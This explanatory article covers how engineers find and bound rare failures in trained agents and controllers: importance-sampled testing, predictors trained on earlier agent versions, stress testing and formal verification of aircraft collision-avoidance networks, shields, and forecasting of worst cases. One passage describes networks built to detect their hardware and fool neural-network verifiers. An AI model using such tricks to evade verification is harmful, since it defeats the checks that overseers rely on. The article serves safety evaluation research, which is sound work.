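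The median of the five driving agents failed about once in 1,000 random episodes. The median humanoid, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, failed about once in 110,000. Testing that humanoid on 100,000 random episodes would have had a 40% chance of finding no failures.

The researchers ran 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different stages of training, for 160,000 episodes each. Later versions were not consistently safer than earlier ones, and the last was not particularly robust.

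### A predictor trained on weaker versions

To learn where an agent fails, one needs examples of its failures, and the finished agent supplies hardly any. Its earlier versions had failed much more often, though, and the training log contained the start and outcome of each episode. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on these logs to estimate

$$f(x, \theta) = P(\text{failure} \mid x, \theta),$$

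where $x$ is the starting situation (a track or a pose) and $\theta$ describes the version of the agent, mainly how far its training had got. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very frequently.

A simplified case shows why a weak agent's failures can help. Suppose $f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ measures the difficulty of situation $x$ and $h$ measures the weakness of agent $\theta$. A version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The network's estimate of $h$ for the finished agent may be far off, but this does not affect the search, because $h$ multiplies every situation's score by the same amount and so does not change their ranking.

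To search for a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with fresh draws until the agent failed. They also tried the simpler method of rerunning the situations that had caused failures during training. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median for five agents with the range in brackets.

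| Task | Random testing | Rerunning old failures | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | Found none | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, random testing would have taken about 77 hours on average to find a failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

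Rerunning the situations that caused old failures found no failures in one of the humanoids, and the upper figure of 220,000 includes the random testing that followed. An agent can evidently learn to handle the exact situations in which it once failed and still fail in similar ones. The predictor did better because it could identify similar situations that were not in the log.

### From a biased sample to a failure rate

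An agent fails far more often in guided tests than in ordinary use, so its failure rate in those tests is misleading. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each failure a weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of meeting situation $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the guided tests. After $n$ tests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t,$$

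where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent failed test $t$ and 0 if it passed. If the guided tests include a situation 500 times too often, a failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose one track in 1,000 has a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on 10% of hairpin tracks and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random tests would probably show no crash. If a tester instead runs 500 hairpin tracks and 500 others, the car will crash about 50 times. Each crash is weighted by the normal share of hairpin tracks divided by their share in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

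The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true rate on average over many repetitions. If $f_*(x)$ is the finished agent's true chance of failing in situation $x$, the average is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f_*(x).$$

This holds for any predictor, as long as every situation in which the agent can fail has some chance of appearing in the guided tests. A bad predictor only makes the estimate noisier. The noise is lowest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$, so the researchers drew situations at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk.

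Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true rate, 95% of the time, took 750 guided episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 random ones. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 guided episodes, compared with 510,000 random ones. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate took hundreds of times more episodes than finding a single failure, because the estimate has to cover all the situations in which the agent fails.

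Importance sampling is still used. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, where the rare event depends on chance in the model's own output. They change the model's weights to make the event more common, then correct for the change. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of event, some with a probability of one in a billion, but their largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

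### When the agent fails somewhere new

DeepMind's predictor works only if the finished agent fails in situations similar to those where earlier versions failed, an assumption Uesato and colleagues state. This is plausible for a humanoid that becomes steadier without changing how it stands, but much less so for an agent that discovers a new strategy.

A car that has always braked before bends might learn, late in training, to cut across the inside of them at full speed. It would no longer crash on sharp bends, as earlier versions did, but it would hit the wall where two gentle bends follow each other closely. The log would contain thousands of such tracks, all recorded as passes, so the predictor would rate them as safe and the search would test other tracks. The same problem would have arisen in hide-and-seek, where a log of the first 300 million episodes would have shown that locking the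 ramps kept the hiders safe.

A mistake like this can also spoil the estimated failure rate. Suppose the car in the hairpin example also crashes every time on another kind of track, which the predictor rates as safe. If one track in 5,000 is of this kind, the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000. About 90% of the time, a set of 1,000 guided tests will include no such track, and the estimate will be around 1 in 10,000. If the tests include one, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 21 in 10,000. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but an operator who runs the tests once will probably get an estimate that is a third of the true rate, and the 50 observed crashes will make it look precise. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that this kind of underestimate can go unnoticed.

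Recent experiments give some idea of how much an agent's failures change during training. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran situations from the training logs of three agents with the finished agents. For a humanoid, 439 of 10,658 situations changed from failure to pass and 406 from pass to failure. Those 406 made up more than half of the finished agent's failures. Much of this may be luck, since a situation that the agent fails half the time will often give different results in two runs, and luck alone would produce about as many changes in each direction. Luck is a less likely explanation for a driving agent, which had 291 new failures and only 227 new passes. A parking agent mostly improved, with 20 new failures and 71 new passes.

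A safer agent can still fail in situations that its predecessor handled. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, retrained a simulated four-legged robot on terrain that a learned risk model rated as dangerous. They estimated by importance sampling that its failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000. In about 120,000 pairs of guided tests, the new system passed 681 that the old one failed, but failed 335 that the old one passed. The same risk model selected the evaluation tests and determined when the retrained policy should take over from the original. If it wrongly rated some terrain as safe, the error could have affected the training, the evaluation and the switching between policies.

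### Testing far from earlier passes

Testers who have no training log, or do not trust it, need another way to find failures. Many test generators take tests on which the agent earned a low reward and modify them to try to lower the reward further. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) argues that this often stops working once an agent is well trained, because its rewards are high almost everywhere. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, however close the agent came to failing.

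Their method places each new test in a large gap between the earlier ones. Until the first failure, all the earlier tests are passes, so the search keeps moving away from situations the agent has handled. This makes sense if failures and passes each tend to cluster.

Finding the emptiest point exactly is impractical when a situation has many dimensions, so the method chooses a value for one dimension at a time. It finds the dimension with the widest gap, picks a value there, keeps only the earlier tests with similar values, and repeats this for the remaining dimensions. If the earlier values on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next value will be close to 1, because 1 is 0.3 from the nearest earlier value and 0.5 is only 0.2 away.

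This procedure favours extreme values, which suits Cart Pole, where a fast-moving cart is hardest to control. For other tasks, the tester can rearrange the scale so that the search favours whichever region they expect to be hardest. In Mountain Car, for example, a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and the researchers expected it to struggle most when it started at rest near the bottom.

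Lin and colleagues compared their method with random testing and four other generators on agents that failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table includes two of those generators: MDPFuzz, which looks for low rewards and unfamiliar states, and G-Model, which trains a generative model to propose tests. The last four columns give the number of tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 runs.

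| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random | Failure-based | MDPFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 | 836 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 | Over 96,000 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 | 4,008 |

MDPFuzz performed best on Mountain Car, where a region of low reward surrounded the failures and the researchers' guess about the hardest starting point was slightly wrong. But its figure leaves out 2,000 preparatory tests, and including them would reverse the result. On the humanoid, the new method's lead over two of the four rival generators was not statistically significant.

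The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from spreading the tests out and how much from knowing which situations were hard. For the humanoid, knowing which situations were hard probably mattered more. Its starting pose has 47 dimensions, and trying just two values in each would take about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ tests, so no practical number of tests can fill the space evenly. This humanoid also failed about once in 900 random tests, over 100 times as often as DeepMind's, so it is unclear how well the method would work on an agent as reliable as DeepMind's.

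The researchers also mapped the failures of agents trained with eight different RL algorithms on the three simpler tasks. With every algorithm, many failures clustered in regions that were predictably hard given the task, so a tester could have foreseen roughly where to look without knowing anything about the agent. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere that only broad testing would find.

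### Counting distinct failures

A search that is rewarded for every failure may find the same one repeatedly. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) built a search that also favours tests unlike its earlier ones. They compared it with a version that is designed only to cause failures, and grouped the failures into types by the path the agent took. On a parking task, their search found fewer failures (a median of 10, against 14.5) but more types (7, against 5). On a driving task it found 5.5 types against 3, and on a humanoid task both searches found only one type.

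Xu and colleagues predict failures by simulating the whole episode in a learned model of the agent and its surroundings. They allowed each search method 50 tests in the real simulator and counted only failures that were not already in the training log. Their best versions averaged 14.5 new failures for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for driving, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best rival predictors. Excluding known failures made a big difference for one version of their driving search, which averaged 36.8 failures, 33 of them exact copies of logged ones.

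Their model learns the agent's behaviour from the training log rather than from the finished agent, so a new strategy could make its predictions wrong, as it could with DeepMind's predictor. The model was also less accurate in new surroundings. Given one parking situation that led to a failure and one that did not, it gave the failure the higher risk 82% of the time for parking spaces in its training data but only 63% of the time for new spaces, compared with 50% for guessing.

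Guided searches have also found failures in a commercial system. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck's planning software, which follows rules and was not trained by RL. They added errors to the truck's estimate of where a nearby vehicle was. In 2,000 random simulations, the truck never collided. They then trained two search methods for 1,000 episodes each and ran both for another 300. Adaptive stress testing, which uses RL to look for likely accidents, caused a collision in about 95% of runs, but the collisions tended to be alike. The other method caused only nine collisions, but they were more varied and involved much more probable errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so a failure found this way is not always the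 planner's fault.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures can give a misleadingly low estimate of the failure rate. In 19 of 20 runs on Mountain Car, G-Model generated 100,000 tests without finding a failure, although the agent failed 56 of 100,000 random tests. An operator who applied the rule of three to one of those runs would have put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, about one-nineteenth of the rate found by random testing. The rule did not apply because G-Model had concentrated its tests in a small part of the range.

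Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, get a valid limit by mixing ordinary tests into the guided ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the tests is guided and the rest are ordinary, then $q(x)$ is at least $(1-\alpha)\,p(x)$, and no failure can have a weight above $1/(1-\alpha)$. When none of $N$ tests fails, their formula puts the failure rate, with 95% confidence, at no more than

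$$\frac{7 \ln 40}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{8.6}{(1-\alpha)N}.$$

If half the tests are guided, this is about $17/N$. An operator who knows which tests were ordinary can get a tighter bound of $6/N$ by applying the rule of three to those alone. Running all $N$ tests at random would have given $3/N$, so a guided search that finds nothing supports a weaker guarantee than the same number of random tests, even though it is much better at finding failures.

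A stronger guarantee requires an assumption about where failures can occur. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) presents a method that protects against unnoticed underestimates of the failure probability if, roughly speaking, making a failing situation more extreme never makes it safe. The isolated failures that Lin and colleagues found suggest that this assumption is often false for trained agents.

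Suppose an agent passes 50,000 ordinary tests and 50,000 guided ones. The operator can say with 95% confidence that this version of the agent fails in no more than 6 in 100,000 situations of the kind the simulator ordinarily produces. The guided tests justify more confidence only if the search is good at finding failures. The operator can check this by running the search on agents with known failures, including some that fail in situations where the predictor's training data shows only passes. If the search finds those failures quickly, then finding none in the new agent is evidence of safety, though it is hard to quantify. If the search misses them, or nobody has run the check, the operator should report the guided tests but not claim a lower failure rate because of them.

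## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving limits on what a controller can do

A mathematical proof can show that an agent will not fail in any situation within a stated range, which even a very good search for failures cannot do. Some of the most thorough attempts at such proofs concern software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect nearby aircraft and advise how to avoid them. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for commercial planes (Xa), large and small unmanned aircraft (Xu and sXu) and helicopters (Xr). The developers computed the advice by dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible collisions through a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, rather than by self-play or other trial and error. ACAS X is the best example for studying limits on an optimised policy, because researchers have worked out these limits more fully for it than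 for agents such as AlphaGo. As with those agents, nobody wrote its advice by hand, so the developers had to find out what the optimiser had produced.

### A policy computed from a model

The older system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed an air traffic controller's opposite instruction. Reversing the TCAS advice would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow a reversal in that situation.

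Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the replacement. The designers supply a model of encounters, which gives the probability of each next state, and a list of costs. A near mid-air collision costs a lot, while an alert or a reversal of earlier advice costs a little. Starting from the moment of a possible collision, the program works back one step at a time and computes for each state $s$

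$$J(s) = \min_a \left[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,J(s')\right].$$

Here $J(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ onwards, $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advice $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The model has up to 10 million states and allows more paths than there are particles in the universe. The calculation takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer because it stores one cost per state instead of listing every path. The count of legal Go positions used a similar shortcut.

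In simulations, the resulting table of advice nearly halved the risk of a near mid-air collision compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. It also surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years by sometimes delaying the alert when another aircraft was at almost the same altitude. Early advice might need reversing, so the best policy is sometimes to wait until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. ACAS X's developers could see this delay before any flight by charting the advice for a whole slice of situations, whereas Move 37 surprised AlphaGo's makers during a match.

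However, the model's accuracy limits how well the policy works. ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS during parallel approaches, in which two aircraft land side by side on neighbouring runways. The designers had not modelled these approaches. A policy that minimises expected cost also allows some collisions when preventing them would require too many alerts.

### Searching for the likeliest near collision

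Since some risk remains, the developers wanted to know which near collisions were most likely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treated this as an RL problem. Their learner is an adversary that controls the chance events in a simulator, which in these tests were the pilots' own manoeuvres. If $x_t$ is the event at time $t$ and $E$ is the set of near mid-air collisions, the learner looks for

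$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \in E.$$

At each step the adversary receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ as a reward. These rewards add up to the log probability of the whole path, so likelier paths earn more. At the end it receives a bonus if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise it loses an amount equal to the closest distance between them. That distance is a risk score, a measure of how close the test came to failure, and it allows the adversary to improve before it has caused any near collisions. The adversaries that attacked KataGo could play any legal move without penalty, but this one loses reward for implausible behaviour.

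The researchers had the ACAS X prototype only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they let the learner choose the random seeds that determine the simulator's chance events. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulation to an earlier point, from which the learner can try something else.

The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, all of which began in positions likely to lead to one. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond to the first advice. With three aircraft, the search found a near collision in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same climb rate, because the messages that determine which aircraft climbs and which descends pass only between pairs. The development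 team already knew about this fault, so the finding was less useful to them, but it is decent evidence that the search can find real faults.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters that only one of them handled badly. Out of 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 where only ACAS X failed and 22 where only TCAS did. In some of the 10, ACAS X alerted later than TCAS because it is designed to avoid unnecessary alerts.

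The search assigns each path a probability density, such as $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. These densities are useful for comparing paths, but they do not give the probability of a collision or a collision rate. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no near collision, the researchers could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

### Turning a table into a network

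ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers worried would not fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice in all the situations between the tested ones.

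In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove facts about every such point. Each network takes five inputs: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle $\theta$ to it, its relative heading $\psi$, and the speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The options are a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary.

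One property is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Let $X$ be the set of inputs with

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

in feet, radians and feet per second. If $N_a(x)$ is the score for advice $a$, the property is

$$N_{\text{clear}}(x) > \min_a N_a(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

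This is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range $X$. The solver searches $X$ for an input that breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of $X$.

### Splitting a network into cases

The units inside the network make verification difficult. Each one computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it is either active and passes on $z$ unchanged, or inactive and passes on zero. Once the solver has fixed the state of every unit, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input breaks the property.

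Suppose a network takes one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. We can prove that the output never exceeds 1 by checking each combination of active and inactive units. If only the first unit is active, the output is $x$, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, the output is $-x$, which is also at most 1. The remaining cases, with both active or both inactive, require $x = 0$, where the output is 0.

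Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units and so $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them. If the input range in the example were 0.2 to 1, the second unit could never be active, so Reluplex would not need to split on it. Reluplex works out such ranges as it runs. It also lets a unit's value be temporarily wrong, tries to repair it, and splits on the unit only after five attempts. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often settle the rest from their ranges alone. Proving the "straight ahead" property for 42 networks took 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network.

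| Situation | Property | Outcome | Hours for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 |
| The same | "Clear" is never the worst-rated advice | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| Intruder ahead, approaching | Never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
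| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | False for 1 | 11 |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right" | Strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| Intruder far away, other conditions | "Clear" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

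One of the false properties exposed a real mistake, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this mistake, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property did not account for.

This shows how much verification depends on whoever writes the properties. For 35 networks, the solver found a violation of a rule that the people who wrote it did not really want, and it could not have found a violation of a rule that nobody wrote down. A new format that researchers released in 2026 lets people state properties that compare several runs of a network or several networks, but people still have to think of those properties.

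### Why large networks remain hard

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Their proof shows that a network can encode a kind of logic puzzle for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The puzzle has a set of switches, each 0 or 1, and many clauses. A clause requires at least one of three switches to be in a given position. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 when their switches are in the right position, the network computes

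$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Adding up the results for $n$ clauses gives $n$ only if they all hold. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

This result concerns the hardest networks, and verifiers have become much faster on many others. Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. One set consists of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with six hours allowed for all of them, or under two minutes each on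 average. Proving all the properties in this set is now an exercise in the MATLAB manual (MathWorks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*).

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Size alone is misleading because a typical question about an image network is whether small changes to one particular picture can change its label, and a proof of this covers a tiny part of the possible inputs. The network in a sentence classification benchmark has only about 4,000 parameters, far fewer than any modern language model.

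The verifier itself may also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and two sets of problems exist to test the verifiers. An AI system, Claude Code, largely built the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. That suggests verifiers will become easier to write, which makes independent checks on their answers more important.

### Safe decisions and unsafe flights

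The "straight ahead" property covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, even the right advice can no longer prevent a near collision. The property therefore doesn't show that the system keeps aircraft apart, which requires following its decisions through a whole flight.

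Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to do this for the same family of prototype networks. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that the network had finitely many possible inputs. They then divided the possible collisions into 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, looking for a path that started at a safe distance.

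They usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed these cases without the rounding, the original networks also let the aircraft collide. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the path. As far as anyone knows, Reluplex's proofs were correct, but none of the properties it proved ruled out these collisions.

When the two aircraft began at different altitudes, random tests averaged 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters, so about 93% of batches of that size would contain none. An operator who saw no collisions in a batch would conclude, by the rule of three, that the collision rate was below two in a million, which is true of random encounters. But in 150 million of these simulations, every collision involved a drone flying slower than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a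 collision with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It applies only if the aircraft uses the rounding, and it only rules out collisions at whole seconds. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to continuous time.

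### Proofs that fail on real computers

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{16}$ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A proof about exact numbers may therefore not hold for the network as it runs on a particular machine, and a verifier that rounds its own calculations can reach a wrong conclusion. Katz and colleagues took steps to keep rounding errors small but said these did not guarantee a correct result.

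Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust and used floating-point error to find inputs that disproved the claim. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently on the machine where they will run. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so this matters most when an operator has reason to distrust the network's supplier.

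The 2026 competition changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample now overrides another tool's proof only if it satisfies the problem's conditions with no tolerance when the organisers run the network. Ladner and colleagues accept that this does not settle the closest cases, because the organisers' own run also rounds.

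### Shields

ACAS X is a safety net for pilots, whose decisions nobody can verify. A shield does something similar for a learned policy. It is a separate component that blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically from a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so it works equally well for a small table or a large neural network.

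Suppose a robot must not cross a line $d$ metres ahead. Each second it can raise its speed by 1 metre per second, keep it or lower it by 1, and it then travels for one second at the new speed $w$. If it brakes every second after that, it will travel another $(w-1) + (w-2) + \dots + 1 = w(w-1)/2$ metres. The shield therefore allows an action only if

$$d \ge w + \frac{w(w-1)}{2} = \frac{w(w+1)}{2}.$$

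At 9 metres from the line and a speed of 3 metres per second, the robot may not speed up, because it would then need 10 metres to stop. It may keep its speed, which requires 6 metres, and it may do so again a second later, when it is 6 metres away. At 3 metres the shield makes it brake, and it travels 2 metres, then 1, and stops exactly at the line.

An allowed action always leaves at least $w(w-1)/2$ metres, which is just enough to stop if the robot starts braking in the next second. The shield can therefore always fall back on braking, so the robot never crosses the line, however long it runs and whatever actions its policy selects. Proving this requires checking only a single step, not examining the policy.

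But the guarantee assumes that the brakes work. Suppose the floor is wet and each attempt to brake has a 5% chance of leaving the speed unchanged for that second. From 3 metres at a speed of 3, a single failure would carry the robot over the line, so the risk is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. If the robot had started braking at 6 metres, the risk would have been about 1%. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

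Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax this requirement. Their shield works with a range of probabilities, such as a 1 to 5% chance of brake failure, and keeps the risk below a chosen limit for the worst values in that range. With a limit of 5%, it would make the robot brake at 6 metres. They prove that the shield allows every policy that is safe in this sense and no others. An operator can estimate the range from data, but the guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence, and it no longer applies if the floor becomes more slippery than it was during the measurements. Someone must still choose what the model includes. If it includes only the line, the shield will not stop the robot from hitting a person standing in front of it.

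### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that Rice's theorem, a general result in computer science, makes proofs of safety impossible. The theorem states that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to arbitrary AI models. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies it to Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

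Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying an ACAS Xu network, because the network performs a fixed number of operations and stops. Its five inputs are 32-bit numbers, so there are at most $2^{160}$ combinations, about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, and in principle a computer could try them all. A 100-second flight consists of 100 network decisions with a model of the aircraft's movement in between, so the same argument applies if that model is also finite. This kind of verification can still require an impractical amount of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly describes the problem as NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete ones.

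Even for Turing-complete systems, the theorem rules out only a method that works on every program, but an engineer needs a proof for just one. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties and making sure that the systems always stop. This is easier for a collision-avoidance controller than for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. Operators of such an agent rely more on containment, as they do with cyber agents.

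## A gridworld with rare traps: forecasting the worst case from ordinary tests

A test normally records only a pass or a failure, so a walking robot that nearly fell gets the same result as one that never wobbled, even though the near fall is a warning about what may happen over a million walks. An operator can keep that information by giving each test a risk score, as Lee and colleagues did with the closest distance between aircraft. The highest scores from a thousand ordinary tests may then indicate how bad the worst of a million uses will be, even if the agent passed them all. This would be especially useful for agents too large to verify and for failures too dangerous to provoke on purpose.

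*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a forecasting method for language models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analysed where the method goes wrong and applied it to an RL agent that crosses a small grid with occasional traps.

### Extending a line

Let $S(t)$ be the share of tests that score above $t$. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the high scores, the natural logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

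$$\log S(t) = a\,t + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores. The highest score in $n$ uses should be close to $Q(n)$, the score that one use in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$ and solving gives the forecast

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Suppose an agent fails when its score reaches 10, and 1,000 tests give $a = -2$ and $b = 0$. About one test in 1,000 then scores above 3.5, so none comes near failing. Each tenfold increase in use raises the forecast worst score by 1.15. The forecast is 13.8/2, or about 6.9, for a million uses, but it passes the failure threshold at a billion uses, where it is 10.4. An operator who had recorded only passes and failures would know much less, since the rule of three would allow up to 3,000 failures in a million uses.

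Now suppose that one input in 100,000 is of a different kind and scores 12. The 1,000 tests will contain no such input 99% of the time, so the line will not change. But a deployment of a million uses will include about ten such inputs, and the agent will fail on them even though the operator forecast no failures. According to the line, a score of 12 should occur once in 26 billion uses.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, after suitable rescaling. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that the maximum stays below $t$ is

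$$\exp\left(-e^{-(t-\mu)/\beta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ sets the location and $\beta$ the spread. When $t$ is large, the inner exponential is a small number $\varepsilon$, and $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ is close to $\varepsilon$. The chance of exceeding $t$ is therefore about $e^{-(t-\mu)/\beta}$, and its logarithm is a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$.

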